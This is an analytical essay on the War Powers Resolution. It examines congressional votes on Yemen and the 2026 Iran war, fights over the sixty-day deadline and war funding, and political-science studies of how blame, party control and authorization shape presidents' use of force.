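It does not explain why the House accepted the result. Its majority could have refused to pass either bill without the Yemen limits, and 54 senators had already voted for a resolution with the same aim. Refusing would have held up policy or money for the whole military over a war in which few Americans were in danger. The final policy bill of 2019 also gave federal employees paid parental leave, which Democrats wanted. Many members probably wanted to end support for the Saudi campaign, but not enough to give up the rest of the bill. That reluctance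 is a weaker motive than the fear of blame Ely described, but it had much the same effect on the president.

### What changed in policy

The most concrete change, the end of American refueling of coalition planes in November 2018, came before either chamber had passed a resolution. Congress probably contributed to it. That April a State Department official, David Satterfield, had told senators that their efforts were "exceedingly helpful" in pressing the Saudis to let food and fuel into Yemen. By November the administration also faced the threat of famine and widespread anger over Khashoggi's murder, so Congress's influence is hard to isolate. The concession also helped Trump, because Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, cited it as one reason not to override his veto.

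Joe Biden ended support for the coalition's offensive operations on his own initiative in February 2021. Democrats now held the presidency and both chambers. In September the House voted 219 to 207 to ban support for the coalition's air strikes, but the final defense bill again omitted that ban, although it extended the one on refueling. Biden's decision had made the wider ban less urgent. In December the Senate voted 67 to 30 against taking up a resolution to block the sale to Saudi Arabia of air-to-air missiles that the administration described as defensive. At least 20 of the 50 senators in the Democratic caucus therefore did not vote to challenge Biden's sale, whereas no one in the caucus had voted to sustain Trump's veto on Yemen.

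## The Iran war of 2026

When Congress voted on Iran in early 2020, the United States and Iran had already stepped back from further attacks. In 2026 it faced a large war that Donald Trump had begun without asking for authorization. American and Israeli forces started bombing Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran retaliated across the region. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) reports that by early May the war had killed 13 American service members and thousands of people in Iran. A ceasefire on 7 April stopped most of the fighting until it broke down in July.

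Republicans controlled both chambers all year, but Democrats repeatedly used the Senate's fast track to force votes on ending the war. Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026) counted 15 such votes in the Senate by 19 November. The table lists 12 of them and four votes in the House.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Measure to end the hostilities | Result |
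|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 18 and 24 March | Senate | Three separate resolutions | Each failed 47–53 |
| 15 April | Senate | Resolution | Failed 47–52 |
| 22 April | Senate | Resolution | Failed 46–51 |
| Late April | Senate | Resolution | Failed 47–50 |
| 13 May | Senate | Resolution | Failed 49–50 |
| 19 May | Senate | Take a joint resolution out of committee | Passed |
| May | House | Concurrent resolution | Failed on a tie |
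| 3 June | House | Concurrent resolution | Passed 215–208 |
| 23 June | Senate | The same concurrent resolution | Passed 50–48 |
| 24 June | Senate | Advance the joint resolution from May | Failed 47–50 |
| July | House | Second resolution | Passed |
| 15 September | House | Third resolution (concurrent) | Passed 220–204 |
| 24 September | Senate | Concurrent resolution from the House | Failed 49–50 |
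| 19 November | Senate | The House's September resolution | Failed 48–51 |

Senator Tammy Duckworth's office (2026) listed the six votes held on the resolutions up to the end of April, none of which drew more than 47 in favor. Senators split almost entirely by party. CBS News' *Senate rejects 4th attempt to curb Trump's war powers in Iran* (2026) reported that on 15 April Rand Paul of Kentucky was the only Republican in favor and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania the only Democrat against.

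The same two senators had crossed party lines in June 2025, when the Senate rejected a similar resolution after an earlier round of American strikes on Iran. According to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats' Iran war powers resolution fails* (2025), five Republicans who had supported the 2020 Iran resolution opposed the 2025 one, including Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. Collins said that Congress should authorize any sustained use of force, but that the 2025 strikes were not sustained. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina argued that Congress could cut off funding for a war it opposed.

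By mid-April 2026, a growing number of Republicans were suggesting they might withdraw their support if the war went past sixty days. The limit gave them a respectable reason to put off a decision, which supports Louis Fisher's complaint about how the law works in practice.

### The letter of 1 May

Trump had reported the war on 2 March, so the sixty days ran out on 1 May. The day before, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". Trump went further on 1 May, writing to congressional leaders that there had been "no exchange of fire" since 7 April and that the hostilities had "terminated", as CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026) reported.

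Hegseth and Trump were making different claims. The ceasefire came 36 days after the report of 2 March. If it only paused the 60-day count, Trump would have 24 days left when the fighting resumed. If it ended the hostilities, any new fighting would start a fresh 60 days. The second claim is much more useful to a president, because he can get another 60 days by stopping the fighting for a while.

Presidents of both parties had made similar arguments. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, points out that Joe Biden treated several years of air strikes on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria as separate episodes. But earlier presidents mostly made this argument about clashes they could plausibly present as unconnected, with no clear expectation of more. Trump was threatening to resume the bombing at any moment, and section 4(a)(1) also covers imminent hostilities,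 which the executive branch has long taken to mean a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire. More than 50,000 American service members were still in the region, and Trump wrote in the letter that the threat from Iran "remains significant".

The blockade of Iran's ports, which American warships had enforced since 13 April, was a bigger problem for his argument. Just Security notes that the Supreme Court treated a blockade as conclusive evidence of war in the *Prize Cases*, which arose from the Civil War, and that the Justice and Defense Departments also consider it an act of war. A blockade works only if ships' captains believe that the navy will fire on them. On 19 April an American destroyer fired on an Iranian-flagged ship and disabled its engine, and marines then seized it. Trump's claim about an "exchange" of fire might be literally true of that incident if nobody on the ship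 shot back, but a test is weak if a president can pass it while his navy is shooting at ships.

Three days after the letter, American forces began Project Freedom, an operation to help merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz. They shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six speedboats. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 5 May that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire, but that these attacks all fell below the threshold of "restarting major combat operations". Trump suspended the operation on 6 May at the request of foreign mediators.

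Hegseth called Project Freedom "separate and distinct" from the original campaign, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that American forces would shoot only if shot at first. But if the operation was separate, Trump should have reported it separately. Anderson observes that earlier presidents who divided a conflict in this way sent Congress a report after each incident, while Trump had not done so, at least publicly. He was treating the blockade and the clashes as part of the old conflict for reporting purposes, but as something new for the purposes of the deadline.

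The evasion explanation accounts for all of this well. Trump conceded the date on which hostilities had begun and still claimed to be complying with the statute. He told reporters the same day that requiring him to get Congress's approval was "totally unconstitutional", but he left that claim out of the letter. Anderson thinks presidents still avoid openly defying the statute because a court might one day rule against them, and because they need more from Congress the longer a war continues.

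### No vote to authorize the war

Members who supported the war could have removed the legal problem by authorizing it. John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, declined to schedule a vote. Under section 6, a member could have forced a vote by introducing an authorization by 1 April. CBS News reported that some Republicans were still drafting an authorization when the deadline arrived.

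The structural explanation does not easily account for this. A president's party should want to support him, and a law making his war legal would have been the most useful support it could give. Party loyalty might still have discouraged a vote, because Trump insisted that he did not need permission and granting it would have implied that he did. Blame avoidance is the simpler explanation. Voting in May to authorize the war would have tied Republicans to high fuel prices and an uncertain outcome, six months before an election. Thune's decision is consistent with both party loyalty and blame avoidance.

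John Curtis of Utah had said he would not vote to fund the war unless Congress authorized it, which is close to what the drafters of the War Powers Resolution had in mind in 1973. But on 13 May he voted against a resolution to end the war, saying the effort wasn't "serious".

That was the Senate's first vote since the deadline. Tim Kaine of Virginia, who led the Democrats' campaign, reminded Republicans that some of them had promised to reconsider after sixty days, and he called the vote "the first test of their fidelity". Three Republicans, Paul, Collins and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, supported the resolution, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Senate rejects bill to halt Iran war despite lawmakers' growing frustrations*. Murkowski had told Hegseth a day earlier that "It doesn't appear that hostilities have ended". The resolution failed by one vote. Six days later the Senate voted to take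 a joint resolution out of committee, with four Republicans in favor and several others absent.

The sixty-day limit seems to have swayed a few senators, though it did not stop the blockade. Collins acted consistently with what she had said in 2025 about sustained fighting. But most of the Republicans who had talked about sixty days either accepted Trump's claim that hostilities were over or found another reason to vote no.

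### The June majorities and the reversal a day later

On 3 June the House voted 215 to 208 to pass a concurrent resolution sponsored by Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat. Four Republicans voted for it, and Trump called them "GRANDSTANDERS". Later that month the administration and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding that extended the ceasefire while they negotiated. Some senators thought this made a vote unnecessary, but Kaine thought it was a good time for one, since Congress could insist on being involved before the fighting started again. The Senate passed the House's resolution on 23 June by 50 to 48.

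The majority depended on which senators were present. Rimmer reports in *Senate walks back rebuke of Trump over Iran war* that Mitch McConnell was in hospital and Dave McCormick was on Air Force One, traveling with Trump to an event in Pennsylvania. If both had attended and voted with most of their party, the vote would have been tied and the resolution would have failed.

CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) called this the first time that "such a measure" had passed both chambers. That is true of concurrent resolutions, but in 2019 and 2020 both chambers passed joint resolutions to end hostilities, and Trump vetoed them.

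Trump did not withdraw any forces. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* still gives a reason to think the vote mattered legally, even if a concurrent resolution can't bind a president. In a 1952 case about Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Once both chambers had told Trump to stop, he could rely only on the powers the Constitution gives him alone, minus Congress's powers over war. The resolution also weakened an old obstacle to lawsuits, because Congress as a body had confronted the president.

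Congress weakened that position the next day. At a lunch with Republican senators on 24 June, Trump berated those who had voted for the resolution and the two who had missed the vote, saying they had undermined his negotiations with Iran. That night Republican leaders brought up the joint resolution that the Senate had taken out of committee in May, and the Senate refused to advance it, 47 to 50, with Paul voting "present". A government lawyer could now argue, as Clinton's lawyers had about Kosovo, that Congress had sent mixed messages.

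Support fell from 50 votes for a resolution with disputed legal force to 47 for one that could have become law. This drop is weaker evidence for the abdication explanation than it appears, because Trump had pressured senators between the two votes and everyone expected him to veto the joint resolution if it reached him. Neither Cassidy nor Paul, the two Republicans who changed their votes, cited the joint resolution's legal force as the reason.

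Cassidy had voted against the resolution of 13 May. He then lost his primary to Julia Letlow, a House member whom Trump had endorsed, and became a swing vote on the war. At the lunch he argued loudly with Trump, telling him that a war meant to last four weeks had lasted four months without achieving its original objectives. He said he would keep voting for the resolutions until he knew more. Within hours Vice President JD Vance and Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy, briefed him privately. Jewish Insider's *Senate blocks effort to advance war powers resolution* (2026) quotes him afterwards: "I am reassured. I had my briefing. My criteria is met."

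Because Cassidy was leaving the Senate, his earlier yes votes fit the abdication and structural explanations equally well. Neither predicts that he would go back to voting no after one conversation. Harold Koh's point about the executive's control of information explains this reversal better, because Cassidy wanted information that the White House could supply in an afternoon. He told reporters he would wait to see whether events turned out as Vance and Witkoff had described. The bombing resumed thirteen days later, but in November he was not among the three Republicans who supported the resolution to end it.

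Paul, who had the longest record of voting against the war, said his opinion had not changed. He voted "present" because hostilities "seem to be over" and because Trump had asked him to consider the president's negotiating position. The negotiating argument is serious, since Iran might well have conceded less to a president whose own Congress had ordered him to stop. But voting "present" also meant accepting Trump's view that the hostilities had ended while negotiations were still going on. Paul returned to voting yes in November.

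The measure would have failed even if Cassidy and Paul had both voted yes, because the vote would have been tied at 49 to 49.

The Senate had reversed itself in much the same way on Venezuela in January 2026. After American forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, five Republicans helped advance a resolution against further military action there. A week later two of them, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Todd Young of Indiana, switched sides after the administration assured them that it had no troops in Venezuela, and Vance cast the tie-breaking vote that killed the measure. In both cases the president kept his freedom to act by giving a few senators assurances that did not bind him.

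None of the 2026 majorities came near the number of votes needed to override a veto. The table is based on the assumption that members who voted for a concurrent resolution would also have voted to override a veto of a joint one.

| Vote in 2026 | In favor | Needed for two-thirds of those voting | Short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 3 June | 215 | 282 | 67 |
| Senate, 23 June | 50 | 66 | 16 |
| House, 15 September | 220 | 283 | 63 |

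In 2019, the Yemen resolution fell 13 votes short of a two-thirds majority in the Senate and 35 short in the House. The Iran war was much larger and Americans were dying in it, yet the majorities against it were smaller. In the House, that is partly because Democrats had controlled the chamber in 2019. In the Senate, the number of Republicans who opposed Trump on Iran fell from eight in 2020 to four at most in the June votes. The structural explanation accounts for this better than blame avoidance does, because by the summer of 2026 the war was unpopular and a vote against it was an easy way to escape blame.

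### The renewed strikes and the second sixty days

In early July Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and on 7 July American forces struck back. Trump wrote to Congress on 10 July, calling the strikes "defensive" and "limited", and declared the same day that the ceasefire was "OVER". Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) noted that the letter suggested open-ended operations, since Trump also wrote that American forces were ready to act until Iran stopped being a threat. Three days later he announced that he was reimposing the blockade he had lifted in June.

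He seemed to be relying on the theory in his May letter, under which the July strikes had started a new conflict with its own sixty days. A report on the strikes of 7 July was due by 9 July, so this second period ended on 7 September. If the ceasefire had only paused the first period, as Hegseth had said in April, the remaining 24 days ended on 31 July. Critics thought the time had run out on 1 May and had never restarted.

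The war continued past all three dates without authorization. In mid-September American and Iranian forces were still exchanging missile strikes on and off. *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times on the 15 September vote, explained the sixty-day rule in general terms but did not mention that a second sixty days had ended eight days earlier. The limit seems to have lost whatever political force it had in May, when several Republicans treated it as the moment to reconsider.

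Democrats had meanwhile begun to use bills that the administration needed as leverage. Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, had proposed an amendment to the annual defense policy bill that would ban money for offensive operations against Iran, but Republicans had blocked it in committee. On 14 July she and her colleagues prepared to stop the bill, which needed 60 votes to move forward. Chris Murphy of Connecticut called it "essentially an Iran war authorization bill", according to Common Dreams' *'End This Illegal War'* (2026). They kept the bill off the floor, which embarrassed the administration but did not cut off any money, because the policy bill does not provide it.

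Congress did provide money, by passing the stopgap spending bill. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that Trump signed it on 2 September and that it kept the government running until 11 December. There is no sign that it limited the war, and Democrats spent the autumn asking for such a limit in the next spending bill. Both chambers had told Trump in June to end the hostilities, yet before the second deadline both agreed to keep funding the armed forces that were fighting. The abdication explanation predicts this of a majority that has voted to stop a war. The evidence would be stronger if the bill had funded only the war. As it was, a member who wanted to refuse the money would have had to close much of the government in September.

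### The votes before and after the midterms

The House vote of 15 September came less than fifty days before the midterm elections. That day, the Congressional Budget Office said the war had cost more than $38 billion by 1 August, and it expected the war to add half a percentage point to inflation heading into 2027. Seven Republicans voted to end the war, up from four in June and July. Two of them, Zachary Nunn and Mariannette Miller-Meeks, represented districts in Iowa, a closely contested state, and a third, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, was retiring.

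Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, defended the war on its merits, arguing that Iran had threatened Americans for decades and that Trump was ending a "forever war" rather than starting one. Speaker Mike Johnson instead told reporters that the conflict was entering a "new phase" that would bring fuel prices down, probably after the election. Nine days later the Senate rejected by a single vote a concurrent resolution that the House had passed.

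Republicans lost both chambers in November. WFTV's *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran* cites an Associated Press survey of more than 100,000 voters, about six in ten of whom thought the United States was wrong to attack Iran. On 19 November the Senate took up the House's September resolution, and support fell from 49 votes to 48. Collins, who had just lost her seat, voted for it, as did Murkowski and Paul.

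The election moved no senators to vote against the war, although a result like that should have moved some if legislators chiefly feared blame. Party discipline explains this better than blame avoidance does, unless Republicans feared blame from Trump. Those who remained in office still had to win primaries in a party he dominated, and Cassidy had just lost his.

The Republican who changed his vote was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was leaving the Senate and had supported the September resolution. He dismissed the new one as a mere statement and told CBS News that he preferred to use the spending bills to replace munitions and to hold Hegseth, whom he called "a failure", accountable. He was claiming to prefer an effective measure to a symbolic one, which is the reverse of what the abdication explanation predicts. His position is less convincing because he could have supported both the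 resolution and the funding limits.

Hindustan Times reports that Hawley acknowledged the voters' message but did not think the current operation amounted to hostilities under the War Powers Resolution. The navy was still blockading Iran's ports. His view resembled the definition of hostilities that Barack Obama's lawyers had used for Libya, but now a legislator was using it to limit Congress's own power. Under the evasion explanation, presidents use such definitions to get around Congress. Hawley's vote suggests that the definitions survive partly because members of Congress find them useful too, although he also indicated that he might vote to stop paying for offensive operations.

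### The fight over money

The September stopgap was due to expire on 11 December. A new one needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, so at least seven Democrats had to support it. Any 41 senators could therefore block a spending bill.

On 1 December Duckworth, Kaine and Jeff Merkley of Oregon proposed their terms in an amendment that would bar funding for force against Iran until Congress authorized it, according to draft wording quoted by Rainey (2026), in *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War*. The amendment made exceptions for defending against Iranian attacks, gathering intelligence, evacuating Americans and giving allies some kinds of support. Truthout's *Democrats Unveil Language to Cut Off Funding for "Offensive" Strikes on Iran* reports that the amendment named the blockade as a use of force, so the navy would lose the money to enforce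 it. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress within three days of any defensive operation and report every 45 days on how the war had affected its readiness.

Like section 5(b), the amendment would require offensive operations to stop unless majorities voted to continue them.

In return, Democrats would approve some of the nearly $70 billion the administration wanted to replace munitions and other supplies. Duckworth suggested $48 billion, the Pentagon's estimate of the war's cost, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats push plan to condition supplemental defense funds* (2026). The administration had been asking for a similar sum since at least July. It had fought for nine months with existing stocks and ordinary budgets, but by December Republicans wanted the new money badly. "We need the supplemental," said Mike Rounds of South Dakota. The length of the war had made the power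 of the purse more useful to the war's opponents.

Several Republicans were willing to negotiate. Thune said he would like to think a compromise was possible, and Hawley called the proposal "pretty sensible". Collins, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, was open to "reasonable restrictions" on offensive operations, though she seemed to want them only on the supplementary money. Murkowski thought Congress could set some limits provided the text made clear that they did not tie the president's hands, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ديمقراطيون يسعون إلى قطع تمويل الحرب على إيران* (2026). Collins and Murkowski had voted repeatedly to end the war, but both became more cautious when the measure could actually stop operations, as the abdication explanation predicts.

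Other Republicans left the decision to Trump. Tom Cole of Oklahoma, chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, said that "we're not sending anything to the president he won't sign", as quoted in Anews' *Senate Republicans consider Iran war funding limits to avert shutdown* (2026). Mike Rogers of Alabama, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, would accept whatever the White House and the Democrats agreed on. Trump could veto the bill, so asking for his views was sensible, but Cole gave up the power to refuse money before the negotiation ended. He did so for a president of his own party, which makes loyalty hard to separate from abdication.

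The Democrats also disagreed about how far to go. Duckworth said that she would oppose any funding bill without the restriction. Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, who expected to lead the House Appropriations Committee from January, doubted that threatening a shutdown was worthwhile, because "shutting the government down does not end the war". She had a point, since American forces would not come home when the money lapsed. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted the language on the blockade to be "finely tuned", because the country sometimes needs to impose one. The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action* reported on 2 December that the amendment's sponsors would not settle for a vote on it. A day later Kaine described the caucus's position as either writing the amendment into the bill or getting a separate floor vote. A separate vote could fail and leave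 the money unrestricted.

The structural explanation does not account for this hesitation, because Democrats needed no Republican votes to block the bill. The evasion explanation does account for the attempt, because it predicts that a majority will turn to the budget when the president ignores its vote. Opponents of the war did so seriously in December, almost six months after the June resolution and after an election victory. "This is the only choice we have," Kaine told the Associated Press.

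The sharpest disagreement was over what the amendment would restrict. John Kennedy of Louisiana, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, said the two parties were "90% there" and were waiting for the White House. In Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026), he called the amendment "a fiction" because the administration already classified everything it did against Iran as defensive. He thought only the ban on funding the blockade would change anything, and he said Democrats had dropped it. Jamal Abdi of the National Iranian American Council, who supported the amendment, agreed that the ban was important. He expected that if the blockade continued, Iran would challenge it and Trump would respond with more "defensive strikes".

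Kennedy may have been wrong about the state of the talks. ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran* (2026), an Associated Press report of 5 December, still listed the blockade among the operations that Democrats wanted to stop funding. Negotiators had not reached an agreement by then and had six days left, although Thune hoped to finish over the weekend. Chris Coons of Delaware, a senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, doubted that Congress could enforce a limit against a president who claimed to be defending the country. Peter Welch of Vermont worried that Trump could move money within the Pentagon and that the dispute would go to court. If the final text leaves out the blockade and bars only "offensive" operations, Trump could sign it, receive the munitions money and go on fighting much as before.

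## What studies of many conflicts found

In Kosovo, Libya, Yemen and Iran, presidents went ahead and Congress failed to stop them. Wars like these can't show how often presidents drop a plan because they expect trouble in Congress (anticipatory restraint), since no war follows when they do. This *selection problem* affects any study that starts from a list of wars.

A made-up example shows how much it can matter. Suppose that over several decades presidents want to use force in 30 crises.

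| What the president expects from Congress | Crises | Wars he fights | Wars Congress stops | Plans he drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or silence | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong opposition | 12 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

If fear of Congress explains all ten dropped plans, Congress prevented a third of the wars that presidents wanted. A historian who looked only at the 20 wars that took place would miss this and conclude that Congress was powerless, since it stopped none of them. The two wars in the second row are also a poor guide, because a president who fights despite strong opposition is probably unusually determined.

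The same figures can overstate Congress's influence. In 2013 Barack Obama was heading for defeat in the House over Syria, but Russia also offered him a better result than a missile strike could have achieved. If seven of the ten dropped plans were abandoned for reasons like Russia's offer, Congress prevented only three wars out of 30.

### Party control and the decision to fight

One way around the problem is to study periods of time instead of wars, so that periods without any use of force stay in the data. In *Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force*, Howell and Pevehouse counted how often the United States used force in each quarter from 1945 to 2000 and tested whether the number varied with the parties' strength in Congress. They found a clear connection for major uses of force but none for minor ones. In a later book, *While Dangers Gather*, which covers half a century of military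 policy, they concluded that presidents are systematically less likely to use force when the other party controls Congress.

The contrast between major and minor force makes a coincidence less likely. If the world had been calmer whenever the president's opponents held Congress, minor uses of force should have fallen too. But the sample is effectively smaller than its 224 quarters, because those 56 years contain only 28 Congresses and party control rarely changes within one.

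Foreign governments may also take care not to provoke a president whose domestic plans are blocked, if they think he will look for successes abroad. He would then use force less often even though Congress had not restrained him. *While Dangers Gather* examines how presidents responded to opportunities to use force, which is better than counting uses of force per quarter, but it does not test whether those opportunities became rarer.

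Evidence from other countries offers some support. *Are Some Democracies More Dangerous Than Others?*, a 2004 dissertation on 29 democracies since the Second World War, found that governments facing strong legislative opposition started fewer conflicts. However, many of those legislatures could remove the government by an ordinary vote, which Congress cannot do.

The American result is an average with large exceptions. Republicans controlled both chambers when Bill Clinton bombed Yugoslavia, and they held the House when Obama bombed Libya.

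### Congress and the public once a war has begun

In *After the Rubicon* (2010), Kriner argued that legislators influence military operations after the fighting starts even when they pass no binding law, because hearings, investigations, bills and public criticism make it politically harder to continue. He first tests the effect of partisan politics on whether presidents start operations, how large they make them and how long they fight, and then the effect of Congress's own actions on the conduct of a war.

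Testing whether hearings shorten wars is hard. Long wars give Congress more time to hold hearings, so a simple count would suggest that hearings make wars longer. A researcher has to compare operations that have lasted equally long so far and check whether those that drew more criticism ended sooner. Even then, heavy losses can cause both the criticism and the withdrawal.

The Beirut deployment, which Kriner covers in a chapter, shows why it is hard to isolate Congress's influence. In October 1983, soon after Congress had authorized the Marines to stay for eighteen months, a truck bomb killed 241 American service members. Ronald Reagan withdrew the Marines in February 1984, more than a year before the authorization expired. Criticism in Congress had grown since the bombing, but so had the other reasons to leave.

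Criticism may influence a president through public opinion. Christenson and Kriner argue in *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency* (2020) that Congress and the courts can seldom formally block a president, who holds back mainly because he expects the public to object. Their work also indicates that public support for a military operation falls when members of Congress call it unconstitutional.

The statistical evidence closest to this claim concerns executive orders, which are instructions a president gives to the government without a new law. *Does Public Opinion Constrain Presidential Unilateralism?* (Christenson and Kriner 2019) tested whether earlier approval ratings helped predict the number of major orders, after accounting for earlier orders. It used vector autoregression, which predicts each of several series from the past values of all of them. Presidents issued more major orders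 as their approval rose and fewer when it was low, which contradicts the common idea that unpopular presidents turn to executive orders as a last resort.

One series can help to predict another without causing it. Executive orders also differ from wars, because a later president can cancel an order without having to withdraw troops under fire. Dey notes in *Presidents and Popularity* that Donald Trump issued close to 100 orders in his first two years, contrary to the pattern of almost sixty years, though many were not significant.

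The Iran war is another awkward case. Tama (2026), in *How Congress Can Still Influence Trump's Iran War*, cites a CNN poll showing that 59 percent of Americans disapproved shortly after the bombing began, yet Trump was still enforcing a blockade nine months later. Tama gives opinion a more modest role. He thinks lukewarm support in Congress and among voters helped persuade Clinton not to send ground troops to Kosovo and Obama not to send them to Libya. On that view, Congress limited the size of those wars, though its votes did not end them.

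### How avoiding blame can restrain a president

John Hart Ely thought that legislators' wish to avoid blame had freed presidents to go to war. In *War and Responsibility*, an article with the same title as Ely's book, Hulme (2025) agrees that legislators want to avoid blame but argues that this tends to restrain presidents. If Congress refuses to share responsibility, the president carries all of it and will hesitate to start a war that might go badly.

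Hulme sets this out as a mathematical model. In simplified notation, a president who fights without authorization expects a payoff of

$$U = p - sf - (1-p)\frac{kf}{\beta}, \qquad p = \frac{f}{f+t}$$

where *f* is the amount of force he uses, *t* is the enemy's strength and *p* is his chance of winning a prize worth 1. Fighting costs him *s* for each unit of force. The last term is the political price of defeat. It rises with the size of the war and falls as Congress's informal support, β, increases, while *k* sets how severe it is. If Congress has authorized the war, the last term disappears.

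With the values from one of Hulme's graphs (*k* = 0.5, *s* = 0.15, *t* = 0.6), the president does best with 1.4 units of force if Congress has authorized the war. Without authorization, he uses about 1.07 units if Congress cares about the goal as much as he does (β = 1), and 0.66 if it cares half as much. When β falls to about a third, he does not fight. In the model, Congress and the courts cannot stop him, so only the blame he expects restrains him.

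In the model, Congress prefers to support a war without voting for it. It agrees to vote only when the enemy is so strong that the president would otherwise do too little, or nothing. The model therefore predicts that presidents will fight small wars without congressional authorization and large ones only with it.

To test this, Hulme measured support for using force in floor speeches by leading members of Congress during nearly 200 crises since 1945. He coded the speeches by hand, counting only those made before any American force was used, and checked the results with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. He expected weak support to rule out a major war, though strong support would not necessarily lead to one. As he expected, presidents who acted against the mood in Congress kept to isolated strikes and deployments that put few Americans at risk. He also lists 24 cases, from Dwight Eisenhower's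 presidency to Trump's, in which an administration felt deterred by a lack of support in Congress.

Some of the history in Hulme's article weakens the evasion explanation. Harry Truman asked congressional leaders whether he should seek approval for the Korean War, and they repeatedly told him not to. In October 1989 the Senate set aside a proposal to authorize force in Panama, then voted 99 to 1 for a statement that the president already had authority to act there. Harold Koh says that officials quietly consulted congressional leaders before the Libya operation and learned that the leaders wanted no public votes.

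Republican representative Jack Kingston openly described the appeal of staying on the sideline in 2014, when Obama was preparing to bomb the Islamic State. He said members who did so could "denounce it if it goes bad, and praise it if it goes well".

Hulme's results have three weaknesses. Members of the president's party may speak in favor of force because they know he wants to use it, in which case their speeches reflect his decision instead of limiting it. Officials who did nothing in a crisis may also blame Congress because it is convenient, so the evidence for the 24 cases of restraint depends partly on how far we trust their accounts. Finally, in the model, presidents ask for authorization only when they expect to get it, which does not fit Obama's request on Syria.

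Hulme's finding also depends on how he measures the size of a war. He defines a full-scale war as one in which hundreds of American combat deaths are reasonably foreseeable. By that definition, presidents since Korea have fought full-scale wars only with authorization, and the deadliest unauthorized conflicts, in Panama and Somalia, each killed fewer than 25 Americans in combat. The Iran war resembles Panama in American deaths (13 by early May 2026), but judged by bombs, cost or Iranian deaths, it is a large war that Congress never authorized. Obama's lawyers had also measured the Libya operation by the danger to Americans.

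Hulme's theory can still explain Iran, perhaps too easily. In a Lawfare article about his research, Hulme (2025) suggested that the White House might have thought Trump's first strikes on Iran, in June 2025, carried little risk after Israel's attacks, and that critics had exaggerated the opposition in Congress. Three-quarters of House Democrats had voted in 2023 to declare a policy of using "all means necessary" to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Both points are reasonable, but if a president's private belief that a war will be easy is enough to explain why he starts it, few wars could count against the theory.

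### Authorization as insurance

Nzelibe's law review article *Are congressionally authorized wars perverse?* describes congressional authorization as a form of political insurance. A president facing a risky war asks for a vote so that others will share the blame if it fails. The danger is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears part of the consequences. If blame deters presidents, authorization could lead them into wars they would have avoided on their own.

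Presidents have talked about it in similar terms. Hulme recounts that Lyndon Johnson wanted members of Congress "tied, bound, and delivered beforehand" over Vietnam. George H. W. Bush wanted them to vote with him before the Gulf War so that "if the thing goes south, they're with me".

These remarks are good evidence of why presidents ask for votes, but not of whether the votes make wars larger. Presidents seek authorization mainly for the wars they expect to be dangerous, so authorized wars would be larger even if authorization had no effect. To isolate its effect, a researcher would need to compare similar crises in which some presidents obtained authorization and others did not, and very few crises are similar enough.

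The argument is still a problem for Ely's proposal that judges should force members to vote. In Hulme's numerical example, a yes vote raises the amount of force the president prefers to use from about 1.07 units to 1.4, even when Congress cares about the goal as much as he does. A vote that informs voters about their representatives could therefore also lead to a larger war.

### Whether war votes cost members their seats

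The abdication explanation depends on members believing that a recorded vote on war can end their careers. The 2002 authorization of the Iraq war should be a good test, because every member could vote on it and the war later became unpopular. *Where Are They Now?*, by Miles and Fein, traces what happened to the members who voted, covering the fifteen years after the invasion. Miles and Fein both worked for Win Without War, a group founded to oppose the war.

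| By 2018 | Voted for the war | Voted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Still in Congress | 20.6% | 37.8% |
| Lost a re-election | 21.7% | 14.7% |

These raw percentages do not adjust for party or for how safe each member's seat was. Nearly all the 156 opponents were Democrats, and most supporters were Republicans, whose party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. The figures are also inconsistent, because the article refers to 16 supporters who lost re-election, but 21.7 percent of the 373 members who voted yes is about 81.

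Even a reliable difference would show only how members fared after the vote. In the fall of 2002, George W. Bush had approval ratings between 60 and 70 percent, most Americans told pollsters that they favored the war, and the usual advice was that voting no was politically dangerous. Members could not know which vote would hurt them later. In the best-known case, Hillary Clinton's support for the war damaged her 2008 presidential campaign.

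Members of Congress who oppose an unpopular war early may do better in elections than those who wait. Benjamin Fordham's chapter in *Checking the Costs of War* (2025) discusses the electoral benefits of early opposition. If these benefits are large, they give some members a reason to seek a recorded vote.

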